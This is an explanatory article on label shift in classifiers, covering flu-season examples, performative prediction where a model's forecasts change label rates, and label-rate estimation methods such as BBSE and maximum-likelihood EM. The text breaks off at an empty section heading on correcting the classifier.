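# Label shift and feedback-induced label change: when P(x|y) stays stable and when it does not

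## The flu-season example and the two kinds of label change

Label shift is a change in how common each class is between a classifier's training data and the data it is later used on, while the cases within each class still look the same. In the usual example, the share of clinic patients with flu rises several times over between summer and January, but flu still causes fever and cough about as often as before. A classifier trained on summer patients will then underestimate every patient's probability of flu, and fairly simple arithmetic can correct the estimates.

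The arithmetic works only if the cases within each class look the same as before. Researchers have mostly studied it for changes in class rates that come from outside the classifier, such as seasons and epidemics. But a classifier's predictions can also change the rates. For example, a forecast of a bad flu season may prompt a vaccination campaign, after which fewer people catch flu. Whether the arithmetic still works then depends on what the forecast led people to do.

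### Features, labels and two ways to split them

A classifier predicts a label, y, from features, x. For flu, y might be whether a patient has flu, and x whether the patient has fever with cough. The source distribution, P, is the population that supplied the labelled training data. The target distribution, Q, is the later population in which someone uses the model, often without labels. Lowercase p and q are probabilities in the source and the target.

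Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution of x and y:

P(x, y) = P(y) P(x|y) = P(x) P(y|x)

The first product, P(y)P(x|y), multiplies the base rate of a label such as flu by the class-conditional distribution, which is the distribution of the features among cases that share that label. The other product, P(x)P(y|x), multiplies the distribution of the features by the probability of the label given those features, which a classifier tries to estimate. Both products always equal the joint distribution, but the choice between them matters when that distribution changes and someone has to guess which factor stayed the same.

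- Label shift: q(y) differs from p(y), while q(x|y) = p(x|y).
- Covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x).
- Concept shift, in the strict sense: q(y|x) differs from p(y|x), while q(x) = p(x).

These definitions draw substantially on *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), who found that the field used its terms inconsistently. Some authors used "covariate shift" for a change that leaves P(y|x) the same, and at least one paper used it for a change in P(y|x). Label shift also has several names. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) lists prior probability shift and target shift, and people who work on medical images also call it prevalence shift.

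Concept shift is a change in what the features mean. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy, hazy areas on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but might label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. Strictly defined, concept shift is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed. The condition on P(x) is useful because label shift also changes P(y|x). Without that condition, every flu season would count as concept shift, which would obscure the stable P(x|y) that makes flu season tractable.

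Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a case in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". Every label is now wrong, but the pictures have the same distribution as the day before, so no number of unlabelled pictures could reveal the change.

### Flu in summer and in winter

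Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have fever with cough, and 10% of other patients do. In summer 2% of the clinic's patients have flu; in winter 20% do. Per 1,000 patients:

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Flu, with fever and cough | 16 | 160 |
| Flu, without that combination | 4 | 40 |
| No flu, with fever and cough | 98 | 80 |
| No flu, without that combination | 882 | 720 |
| Chance of flu given fever with cough | 16/114 = 14% | 160/240 = 67% |
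| Chance of flu without it | 4/886 = 0.5% | 40/760 = 5% |

A patient with fever and cough has a 14% chance of having flu in August and a 67% chance in January, even though four in five flu patients have these symptoms in both months. A doctor who names the more likely diagnosis would be right to say "something else" in August and "flu" in January.

The update is tidier in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

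odds of flu given symptoms = prior odds of flu × P(symptoms | flu) / P(symptoms | no flu)

The likelihood ratio for fever and cough is 0.80/0.10 = 8 in every season. The prior odds of flu rise from 2/98, or about 0.020, in summer to 20/80, or 0.25, in winter, a factor of 12.25. The odds for a patient with fever and cough therefore rise by the same factor, from about 0.163 to 2. So do the odds for a patient without the combination, from about 0.0045 to 0.056.

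Under label shift, the factor of 12.25 depends only on the label rates, not on the symptoms. It is the ratio of two importance weights, where a label's weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) is its target rate divided by its source rate. The weight is 10 for flu and about 0.82 for no flu. Someone with a well-calibrated summer model (one whose stated probabilities match the observed frequencies) could turn it into a winter model by multiplying all its odds of flu by 12.25, whether the features were two symptoms or a million pixels.

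Wrongly assuming covariate shift leads to a large underestimate of the winter flu rate. The share of patients with fever and cough rises from 11.4% in summer to 24% in winter, so P(x) has changed. Applying the summer values of P(y|x) to the winter patients gives an estimated flu rate of 3.7%, while the true rate is 20%.

The same effect occurs with real clinical tests. CDC's *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Influenza*, guidance for laboratory directors from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, includes a table for a rapid test that correctly gives a negative result to 98% of people without flu. When 2.5% of the people tested have flu, a positive result is right 39–56% of the time. When 20% have flu, it is right 86–93% of the time. Bayes' rule gives these ranges for a test that detects between half and all of the true cases. The agency's page for clinicians, CDC's *Rapid Influenza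 Diagnostic Tests*, calls that detection rate, the sensitivity, a "fixed characteristic of a test", which is the label shift assumption.

### The pneumonia predictor

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018), which gave label shift much of its present form in machine learning, opens with a thought experiment. In August, someone trains a pneumonia classifier on the previous year's chest X-rays, using physicians' diagnoses as labels. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. The deployed model flags roughly 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% in January.

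The model hasn't changed, so the incoming X-rays must be different. The open questions are whether the model is still accurate and how many patients have pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues suspect more than 5%, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare should tend to classify uncertain cases as healthy. For example, suppose the model detects half of all pneumonia cases. To flag 0.1% of patients in August, it must also have wrongly flagged about 0.05% of the healthy ones. If both rates still hold in January, a 5% flag rate means that about 9.9% of patients have pneumonia.

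Both rates still hold if the X-rays of pneumonia patients, and those of everyone else, look as they did in August. The paper assumes this, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). Under this assumption, the method it introduces, Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), recovers the new label rates from a classifier's confusion matrix (a record of its right and wrong answers for each class) and the classifier's outputs on unlabelled target data.

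Label shift can also come from how developers assemble the training set. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train vision systems on equal numbers of images per class, while real image streams are rarely so even. The label rates therefore differ from the first day of use.

### Why it matters that diseases cause symptoms

We can expect the symptoms of flu to stay the same when its prevalence rises tenfold, because flu causes the symptoms, and the virus acts the same way in a patient however many other people have it. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, generalized this intuition into a principle they call independence of mechanism and input. The mechanism is the distribution of an effect given its cause. They assume it carries no information about how common the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to believe the other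 has changed.

The kind of shift to expect depends on whether a classifier predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. In causal learning, the features cause the label, so the mechanism is P(y|x) and covariate shift is the natural assumption. In anticausal learning, the label causes the features. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of handwritten digits: a person intends to write a 7, that intention guides the hand that produces the image, and the classifier infers the intended digit from the image. The mechanism here is P(x|y), so a change in P(y) should change P(y|x) but leave P(x|y) the same.

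Diagnosis is mostly anticausal, which is why the literature on label shift uses so many disease examples. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) applies the reasoning to dengue, where health workers may lack a gold-standard test and a classifier can work from temperature, vomiting and white blood cell count. Weather forecasting is causal, since today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls the idea of label shift "incoherent" there. The causal direction isn't always so clear. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify credit card fraud as "features cause label", reasoning that a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, but one could equally argue that a thief's intention causes the odd purchases.

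Some indirect evidence supports the independence principle. If P(x) carries no information about P(y|x) in causal problems, extra unlabelled examples shouldn't help a model on those problems, but they might help on anticausal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven regression datasets that they judged anticausal (p = 0.016), but gave no significant gain on the nine that they judged causal (p = 0.65). The samples are small, and they acknowledge that sorting the datasets was partly a matter of judgement. The comparison also doesn't establish whether P(x|y) stays stable over time in any given clinic.

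Having no reason to believe that P(x|y) changed does not show that it stayed the same. The argument assumes that nothing unobserved influences both label and features, but with flu, age could easily influence both. The CDC reports that rapid tests detect flu antigens better in children's specimens than in adults', so a season with an unusually high share of cases in children would raise the test's overall sensitivity, which the argument treats as a fixed characteristic.

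### When the model moves the label rate

So far, the change in P(y) has come from outside the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, demographic change, public health interventions and evolving clinical practice as causes of changes in disease prevalence. The last two may be responses to a model's output, in which case the cause is not entirely external.

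Since 2020, machine learning researchers have called this performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data on which people later judge it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, and this may be intended. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend resources on helping them graduate.

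The theory centers on the distribution map, D(θ). The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns features into predictions, and D(θ) is the distribution over features and labels that results from deploying the model with those parameters. Perdomo and colleagues suggest reading D(θ) causally, as the distribution we would observe if we intervened to set the model's parameters to θ. In their basic version the map never changes, so deploying the same model always produces the same distribution.

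That leaves no room for winter. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add it back by mixing two sources of data at each time t:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

The first part changes in response to the model (endogenous change), while the second, P_t, drifts independently of it (exogenous change). The number α_t, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Lee and Zrnic consider a mixture of the two normal. Flu is an example, since the season raises the rate while interventions that follow the forecasts lower it.

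D(θ) covers features and labels together, so its definition doesn't specify which of them changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the original paper, note that performativity can appear in both. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, sort model-induced changes into concept shift and covariate shift. Their scheme omits performative label shift, in which the deployed model changes P(y) but leaves P(x|y) unchanged. The flu arithmetic would carry over unaltered only in that case, so whether it does depends on what happens to P(x|y) when the model changes P(y).

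Suppose the winter clinic's flu model prompts a vaccination drive that halves the flu rate, from 20% to 10%. If the vaccine prevents half the infections, evenly across patients, and those who still catch flu are as ill as before, then 80% of them still have fever with cough. P(x|y) has stayed the same, and a patient with those symptoms has a 47% chance of flu, as the odds rule gives. If the vaccine also makes the remaining cases milder, so that only 50% of them have fever with cough, then P(x|y) has changed. A patient with those symptoms now has a 36% chance of flu, and 14% of all patients have the symptoms. If the clinic estimated the flu rate from that 14% using the old figure of 80%, it would get 5.7% instead of the true 10%.

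## Working out in advance whether P(x|y) will hold

Whether P(x|y) stays the same depends mostly on the order in which the label becomes settled, someone records the features, and the model's output takes effect. A developer usually knows this order before deployment. In the vaccination example, the forecast comes first, then infection, then symptoms, so the forecast can change how many people have flu without changing the symptoms flu causes. A bank, by contrast, collects a loan application, predicts the risk of default and then sets an interest rate, so the features already exist before the prediction can affect the outcome. If the default rate then changes while the applications stay the same, a short proof shows that label shift is impossible.

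### Four questions to ask before deployment

1. Is y settled before anyone records x?
2. Can the model's output affect y after someone has recorded x?
3. Can the model's output affect x?
4. Can the model's output affect which cases enter the data, or which of them get a label?

The label shift assumption is safest when y is settled first and the other three answers are no.

A patient has flu before a nurse takes their temperature, so the argument from independence of mechanism and input gives a reason to expect a stable P(x|y). Borrowers, however, fill in an application before they default or repay. If a recession begins after the applications come in, more borrowers will default but the applications won't change, so P(x|y) will change even without feedback from a model. Whether to expect a stable P(x|y) also depends on how the developer defines the label. Models for "has flu today" and "will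 be in hospital with flu within a month" might use identical features, but only the first label is settled when the patient walks in.

Even with a settled label, P(x|y) can change if a class contains subclasses whose proportions change. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) warn in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that some changes in P(y) are not label shift, and give plankton as one example. Ecologists often group plankton species into broader classes when estimating how common they are, and growth in a class often comes from only one of its species. Suppose a class has two equally common species, and a classifier recognizes 90% of the first and 50% of the second, so 70% of the class. If the second species triples in number while the first stays the same, the classifier will recognize only 60% of the class, even though each species looks the same as before. González and colleagues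 point out that this would be ordinary label shift if the labels were the species themselves.

The question about later effects on y concerns what people do with the predictions. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) models such effects by shifting the probability of y = 1 at each x by an amount linear in the classifier's output for that x. The output can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. For example, if a navigation app predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers may fill it. A developer who expects such effects can end the check here, because P(x|y) will change.

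A model can also change the features without changing the label, as when borrowers rearrange their finances to get a better score but are no more likely to repay. Some interventions change both, such as a vaccine that prevents some cases of flu and makes others milder.

Selection is harder to judge, because some kinds preserve P(x|y) and others don't. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) distinguishes selecting cases by their labels, which produces label shift, from selecting them by their features, which produces covariate shift. In the winter clinic, 200 of every 1,000 patients have flu. Suppose a symptom-checking app persuades half of the people without fever and cough to stay at home. The clinic now sees 620 people, 180 of them with flu, and the share of flu patients who have fever with cough rises from 80% to 89%. P(x|y) has changed, but the chance of flu is still 67% with those symptoms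 and 5% without them. Schölkopf and colleagues cite earlier work by Storkey on this pattern, in which selecting cases by a consequence of their features in an anticausal problem changes both P(y) and P(x|y).

If the app had persuaded half of the people without flu to stay at home, regardless of their symptoms, P(x|y) would have stayed the same. An app could hardly do that, because a model's output for a case depends on that case's features. When people respond to individual outputs, their responses will therefore usually vary with x, even among cases with the same label. Feedback that affects a whole class evenly usually has to come from something less specific to each case, such as a regional forecast or a published threshold.

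Most of the feedback loops that Fybish and Susnjak list, following Pagan and colleagues, fit one of the four questions. In an outcome loop, a decision changes the outcome. In feature and adversarial loops, the features change. Sampling loops change how much of the data comes from each population. ML model loops arise when earlier predictions determine later training data, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the loans it approved. In an individual loop, a decision changes a person's characteristics, which could mean y or x, so a developer would still have to ask which changes and when.

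Several of these things may happen at once, as in Lee and Zrnic's mixture of endogenous and exogenous change. If both parts have the original P(x|y), so does the mixture, whatever the proportions. If P(x|y) changes in either part, it generally changes in the mixture too.

### Six cases

The table applies these questions to six cases. It assumes that the classes overlap but have different feature distributions.

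| Case | Example | P(y) | P(x) | P(x∣y) | P(y∣x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside change in y | Flu season begins | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Feedback on who takes part, by class | A forecast brings more people with flu to the clinic, whatever their symptoms | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Feedback on y before x arises | A forecast prompts vaccination, which prevents some infections | Changes | Changes | Same | Changes |
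| Action on the prediction after x is fixed | A bank charges risky borrowers more | Usually changes | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Features altered with y fixed | Borrowers rearrange their finances to get a better score | Same | Usually changes | Changes | Usually changes |
| Labels recorded selectively (distributions among labelled cases) | A bank sees repayment only on loans it approved | Usually changes | Changes | Usually changes | Same if selection depends only on x |

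Flu season, the forecast that brings people in, and the forecast that prompts vaccination all produce the same pattern, so an analyst can't tell from these four distributions whether a label shift came from the model or from outside. With selective labels, the population may not have changed at all.

González and colleagues made a similar table for the classical types of shift, partly to fill in entries that earlier work had left open. In their row for concept shift, P(x) stays fixed and the other three distributions change. The same usually happens when someone acts on a prediction after recording x. One of their examples is a change in the threshold above which a continuous measurement counts as positive. Raising the threshold turns some positives into negatives without changing anyone's features.

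The table assumes overlapping classes because, without overlap, P(y|x) may stay the same under label shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that label shift and covariate shift can hold at the same time if the label is deterministic. In an example from González and colleagues, one class is spread evenly over one interval and the other over a separate interval. Making one class more common changes P(x), but every point still belongs to the same class.

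### Why label shift has to change P(x)

Take two classes, and let π be the share of cases with y = 1. The overall distribution of the features is a mixture of the two class-conditional distributions:

P(x) = π P(x|1) + (1 − π) P(x|0)

Suppose that some other rate, π′, gave the same P(x) with the same P(x|1) and P(x|0). Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

(π − π′) [P(x|1) − P(x|0)] = 0 for every x

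If the two classes are distinct, the bracket is nonzero for some x, so π must equal π′. (With continuous features, "some x" means a set of values with positive probability.) Only one label rate is therefore compatible with a given P(x) and pair of class-conditional distributions. So if P(y) changes and P(x) does not, at least one of P(x|1) and P(x|0) must have changed.

González and colleagues make the same point by arguing that if label shift could leave P(x) unchanged, the two classes would be indistinguishable and nobody could learn to classify them.

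The bank that Perdomo and colleagues describe makes a good numerical example. Suppose that the only feature is whether an applicant has a lot of debt. At the standard interest rate, 20% of high-debt borrowers and 5% of low-debt borrowers default. The bank then starts charging high-debt borrowers more, which raises their default rate to 30%. Per 1,000 borrowers:

| | Standard rate for all | Higher rate for high debt |
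|---|---|---|
| High debt, default | 60 | 90 |
| High debt, repay | 240 | 210 |
| Low debt, default | 35 | 35 |
| Low debt, repay | 665 | 665 |
| Share with high debt | 30% | 30% |
| Default rate | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Share with high debt among those who default | 63% | 72% |
| Share with high debt among those who repay | 27% | 24% |

Both class-conditional distributions have changed. An analyst who assumes label shift and estimates the new default rate from the applications alone would solve 0.30 = 0.632π + 0.265(1 − π) for π and get 9.5%, the old rate. More applications wouldn't help, because P(x) hasn't changed. The distribution of anything computed from x, including a classifier's outputs, is also unchanged, so BBSE would return the old rate too.

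P(x|y) can change while P(y) stays the same, so the converse of the result is false. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin. The probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where the feature X is either +1 or −1, μ is the feature's own effect, θ is the model's parameter and ε is the strength of the performative effect. If both values of X are equally common, half of all tosses come up heads whatever θ is. But with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, raising θ from 0 to 0.5 raises the share of heads that have X = +1 from 70% to 80%, a change that someone monitoring only the label rate would miss.

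### Three or more classes

With k classes, the mixture is P(x) = π₁P(x|1) + … + πₖP(x|k). Two sets of label rates that gave the same P(x) would have to satisfy

(π₁ − π₁′) P(x|1) + … + (πₖ − πₖ′) P(x|k) = 0 for every x

With more than two classes, the class-conditional distributions must be linearly independent, not just different from one another. This means that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero. Then each rate must equal its counterpart, and the conclusion is the same as for two classes. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove that this condition is sufficient, and in general necessary, for the label rates to be unique.

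It can fail even when P(x|y) is different for every class. Suppose the clinic distinguishes flu, colds and neither, and that fever with cough occurs in 80% of people with flu, 45% of those with colds and 10% of those with neither. In a group that is half flu and half neither, 45% of people have fever with cough, the same as among people with colds. Replacing 100 people with colds with 50 who have flu and 50 who have neither therefore changes P(y) but leaves P(x) and P(x|y) the same.

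One yes-or-no feature can't separate three classes. When x and y each take finitely many values, Schölkopf and colleagues require the matrix of P(x|y) to have full rank, which is possible only if x can take at least as many values as y. Recording another symptom would usually solve the problem.

For continuous features, Garg and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition, strict linear independence. Without it, changing dependent distributions at a single point of zero probability could make them independent, even though the change would not affect any data. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also assumes linear independence, for a broader model that includes an unknown function of x. It also requires that every class still occurs in the target.

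### Multiplying everyone's risk by the same factor

One kind of change comes close to being an exception. Suppose that something happens after the applications come in that multiplies every borrower's risk of default by the same factor, c. The default rate becomes cπ, and the factor cancels in Bayes' rule:

new P(x|1) = P(x) × c P(y=1|x) / (cπ) = old P(x|1)

There are more defaulters, or fewer, but their features have the same distribution as before. The borrowers who repay are different:

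new P(x|0) = P(x) × [1 − c P(y=1|x)] / (1 − cπ)

This equals the old P(x|0) only if c = 1 or if everyone had the same risk to begin with. For example, if the risks at the standard rate doubled to 40% and 10%, the overall default rate would be 19%. High-debt borrowers would still make up 63% of defaulters, but their share among those who repaid would fall from 27% to 22%.

Although that change looks small, an estimate based on the label shift assumption would still be 9.5%, half the true rate, because P(x) hasn't moved. Someone who learned the true rate of 19% from another source would do much better. The odds rule would then give high-debt borrowers a 36% chance of default and low-debt borrowers a 10.5% chance, fairly close to the true 40% and 10%. The approximation is better when the outcome is rare for everyone, because P(x|0) then barely changes.

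The same algebra appears in research on learning from data in which only some of the positive examples are labelled. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) describes a common assumption, formalized by Elkan and Noto, that every positive example is equally likely to be labelled, which makes the labelled positives representative of all positives. The paper adds that real datasets often violate this assumption. A bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk violates the analogous condition by design, since it treats borrowers differently.

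### Does a self-fulfilling prediction cause label shift?

Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, also use the example of a lender whose high interest rates cause defaults. They write that this self-fulfilling prophecy "leads to label shift", citing Lipton and colleagues for the term. They contrast it with what they call class conditional shift, which occurs when borrowers manipulate their profiles.

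The self-fulfilling prophecy is not label shift in the strict sense, though the term is natural because the default rate does shift. Lipton and colleagues define label shift by the condition p(x|y) = q(x|y). If the borrowers' features were fixed before the lender set the interest rate, the lender's data cannot meet that condition, because the prophecy changes P(x|y), just as manipulated profiles do.

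The term does fit the main example that Bracale and colleagues study. In their reverse causal model, people respond to the deployed model by choosing an action, and the distribution of x and y given that action stays the same. In the Coate–Loury model of the labour market, the action is acquiring a skill, which is also the label. The employer sees a test score whose distribution depends only on whether the worker has the skill, so P(x|y) stays the same. If the action were something other than the label, P(x|y) could change, because the mix of actions among people with a given label might change.

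The type of shift also depends on what the bank includes in x. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could predict default conditional on the interest rate. If the rate is a feature, charging more changes P(x) but can leave P(y|x) the same, which would be covariate shift. But to learn P(y|x), the bank would need past data in which similar borrowers paid different rates. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss this difficulty for outcome performativity in general, where data collected under a single model may not show what would have happened under other predictions.

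### The label's place in the causal graph

Kehrenberg and colleagues ask whether the distribution map changes the true label as well as the features. The label keeps its original value in strategic classification, where people change x, but it changes in outcome performativity, where the distribution of x stays the same. P(x|y) changes in both of these much-studied settings. It can stay the same when y changes first and x then arises from the new y, so a developer needs to know both whether and when the label changes.

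*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) makes this order explicit with a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. The paper classifies drift by which part of the model has changed. Exogenous drift affects variables that have no causes in the graph. Endogenous drift changes how a variable depends on its causes, and the paper calls it target drift if that variable is y. Confounder drift changes a common cause of a feature and the label, and structural drift adds or removes causal links.

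The effect of target drift depends on whether y is a leaf, a variable with no effects in the graph. Barboza and colleagues show that at a leaf, target drift changes P(y|x) but not P(x). Loan default is a leaf if every feature comes from the loan application. Together with the uniqueness proof, this means target drift at a leaf is never label shift, provided the classes are distinct. If y is not a leaf, P(x) may change as well, as it does when flu causes fever.

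P(x|y) can change even when the label is not a leaf. Suppose the features are age and fever, age affects the risk of flu, and flu causes fever. A vaccination drive aimed at older people changes how flu depends on age. Flu patients are then younger on average, so P(x|y) has changed, even though flu still causes the same fever in a patient of any given age. Target drift is label shift in the strict sense only if none of the features causes y.

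Barboza and colleagues compare their categories with older terms but do not include label shift. They match exogenous drift with covariate shift, and the other categories with changes in P(y|x). A flu epidemic would be hard to place in these categories if all the features were symptoms. Flu would have no causes in the graph, which suggests exogenous drift. But flu would also be the target, and the epidemic would change both P(x) and P(y|x).

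When the assumption fails for the whole population, a developer who knows the graph can sometimes find smaller groups in which it holds. The vaccination drive for older people leaves P(fever | flu, age) unchanged, so the label shift arithmetic still works within each age group, with a separate flu rate for each.

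## Estimating the new label rates and correcting the classifier

The flu arithmetic so far has used the true winter rate of 20%, which nobody at the clinic would know in January. The clinic does have a classifier, some labelled patients from the summer and many unlabelled patients from the winter. Under label shift, BBSE can estimate the winter rate from these.

### From the share flagged to the share with flu

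BBSE works with the classifier's outputs, written ŷ, instead of the features. A fixed classifier's output depends on a patient only through x. If flu patients have the same distribution of x in both seasons, they must also have the same distribution of ŷ, and likewise for patients without flu:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

This holds for any fixed classifier, however inaccurate. The law of total probability then gives the share of target cases that receive each output:

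q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The clinic can estimate the left-hand side by counting the classifier's outputs on its unlabelled winter patients. It can estimate p(ŷ|y) from labelled summer patients that it kept out of the training data. The only remaining unknowns are the new label rates, q(y), and there is one equation for each possible output.

Suppose the classifier flags everyone who has fever with cough. It flags 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others, and this winter it flags 24% of all patients. If π is the flu rate, then 0.24 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π), so

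π = (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

This gives the same importance weights as before, 10 for flu and 0.816 for no flu.

With more classes, the same calculation needs a matrix. Lipton and colleagues use the confusion matrix C of joint probabilities p(ŷ, y), so that q(ŷ) = Cw and therefore w = C⁻¹q(ŷ). For the clinic, this means solving two equations:

0.24 = 0.016 w(flu) + 0.098 w(no flu)

0.76 = 0.004 w(flu) + 0.882 w(no flu)

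The solution is again 10 and 0.816.

BBSE requires two conditions besides label shift. First, every class that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. A disease that first appears in winter has no column in the matrix, so BBSE would divide its patients between flu and no flu according to how often the classifier flags them. Second, the matrix must be invertible. With two classes, this only means that the classifier must flag them at different rates. With more classes, the earlier linear independence condition must hold for the classifier's outputs instead of the features. A developer can check invertibility on source data before deployment.

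A reasonable classifier can still fail that check if one class is rare. A summer model that names the more likely diagnosis never predicts flu, since even patients with fever and cough have only a 14% chance of it, so the flu row of its confusion matrix is all zeros. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead, or merging classes. The summer model's average probability of flu is 11.3% among flu patients, 1.8% among other patients and 3.7% among all winter patients. The same formula then estimates the winter flu rate as (3.71 − 1.81)/(11.32 − 1.81), or 20%.

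Buck and Gart published a version of this estimator in 1966, in epidemiological work comparing screening tests with reference tests. Lipton and colleagues write that they learned of it only after submitting their own paper. Their 2018 paper added error bounds and applied the idea to data such as images, which have far more features than labels.

### How far off the estimate can be

The share of patients that the classifier flags varies by chance. If it flags 24% of winter patients on average, the standard error in a sample of 1,000 is √(0.24 × 0.76/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. BBSE divides by the gap between the flag rates for patients with and without flu, 0.70, so the standard error of the estimated flu rate is about 1.9 points. An estimate of 20% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16–24%.

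A weak classifier has a smaller gap. One that flags 40% of flu patients and 30% of the others would flag 32% of the winter patients, and the standard error of the estimated flu rate would be almost 15 points. The estimate would still be right on average, but the clinic would need nearly 60,000 patients to make it as precise as before.

These figures hold only if the 80% and 10% are known exactly. If the clinic estimated them from 1,000 labelled summer patients, only about 20 of whom had flu, the total standard error rises from 1.9 to about 3.4 points. With 500 patients from each class, it would be about 2.5. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend labelling equal numbers from each class if developers can choose which examples to label and don't know what the target rates will be.

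Their error bound covers all of these effects. With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and k classes, it says that with high probability, once n is large enough,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) × (‖w‖² log n/n + k log m/m)

where ŵ is the estimated vector of weights, c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The singular value measures how visible a change in the label rates is in the classifier's outputs, for whichever change is hardest to see. If some change barely affects the outputs, σ is close to zero, and inverting the matrix turns a little noise into a large error. If the classifier can't distinguish two classes at all, σ is zero and the method fails.

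Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals only the rate of the rarest class, which is 0.02 for the summer clinic. The fever-and-cough rule has a σ of about 0.015 there, but about 0.35 on data with equal numbers of patients with and without flu. Developers can compute σ from labelled source data alone, and Lipton and colleagues suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ.

They tested BBSE in 2018 on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. To create label shift, they resampled the images to change the class rates. On MNIST, BBSE's error fell faster as the sample grew than that of kernel mean matching, an earlier method that compares whole feature distributions and was feasible only up to about 8,000 examples. CIFAR-10 was too large for kernel mean matching, so they compared BBSE's corrections only with an uncorrected classifier.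 The corrections improved predictions.

These datasets are now easy, and resampling within classes guarantees that P(x|y) stays the same. Most later experiments use the same design, so they measure how well a method estimates the label rates when the assumption holds but give no evidence about how often it holds in practice.

### The likelihood route

BBSE in its basic form uses only the predicted class and ignores how confident the prediction was. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker had proposed a method that uses the probabilities. It finds the label rates that make the observed target data most likely, using the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

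1. Start with the source label rates as the current estimate, π(y).
2. For each target case, multiply the classifier's probability for each label by π(y)/p(y), then rescale the results to sum to one.
3. Average these probabilities over all target cases to get a new π(y), and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

The clinic's estimated flu rate starts at 2%, rises to 3.7%, 6.3%, 9.5% and 12.7%, and eventually settles at 20%. The first pass averages the summer probabilities. That average is too low because the summer probabilities are based on a low flu rate, which each later pass replaces with a higher one.

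Garg and colleagues call this estimator Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS). EM is one way to compute it. The likelihood is concave in the weights, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not also a global maximum.

MLLS depends on the size of the probabilities, so it needs a calibrated classifier. If the summer model gave patients with fever and cough a 30% chance of flu instead of the correct 14%, and was right about everyone else, EM would settle at 27% instead of 20%. BBSE would still give 20%, because the same patients would have the highest scores and the clinic would have measured how often flagged patients have flu.

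Garg and colleagues prove that MLLS converges to the true weights if the classifier is canonically calibrated and has an invertible confusion matrix, which BBSE also needs. Canonical calibration means that among all source cases that receive the same full set of probabilities, the labels occur with those probabilities. Matching each label's probabilities to its observed frequencies separately is not enough. In a two-class example, they show that the error from an uncalibrated classifier is proportional to both its miscalibration and the size of the shift, so the method is least reliable for large shifts, where correction matters most.

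Garg and colleagues also show that the two routes are closely related, because a confusion matrix is a crude way of calibrating a classifier. Suppose we give everyone the classifier flagged in summer the same new score, equal to the share of that group who had flu. The new scores are calibrated by construction, but a borderline case now has the same score as an obvious one. They show that BBSE amounts to estimating the rates from these coarse scores. This loses nothing for the clinic, where one yes-or-no feature allows only two different scores, but it can lose a lot for an image classifier.

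To test whether the coarse scores caused the difference in performance, they ran MLLS on the scores from the confusion matrix. It did about as well as BBSE on simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. With finer calibration, the mean squared error of MLLS was two to ten times lower than BBSE's, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage of MLLS therefore came from the extra detail in the probabilities, not from maximizing a likelihood.

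Their error bound for MLLS has one part that shrinks as the clinic sees more unlabelled winter patients and another that depends on miscalibration. To reduce the second part, the clinic would need more labelled summer patients or a better calibration method.

### Correcting the classifier

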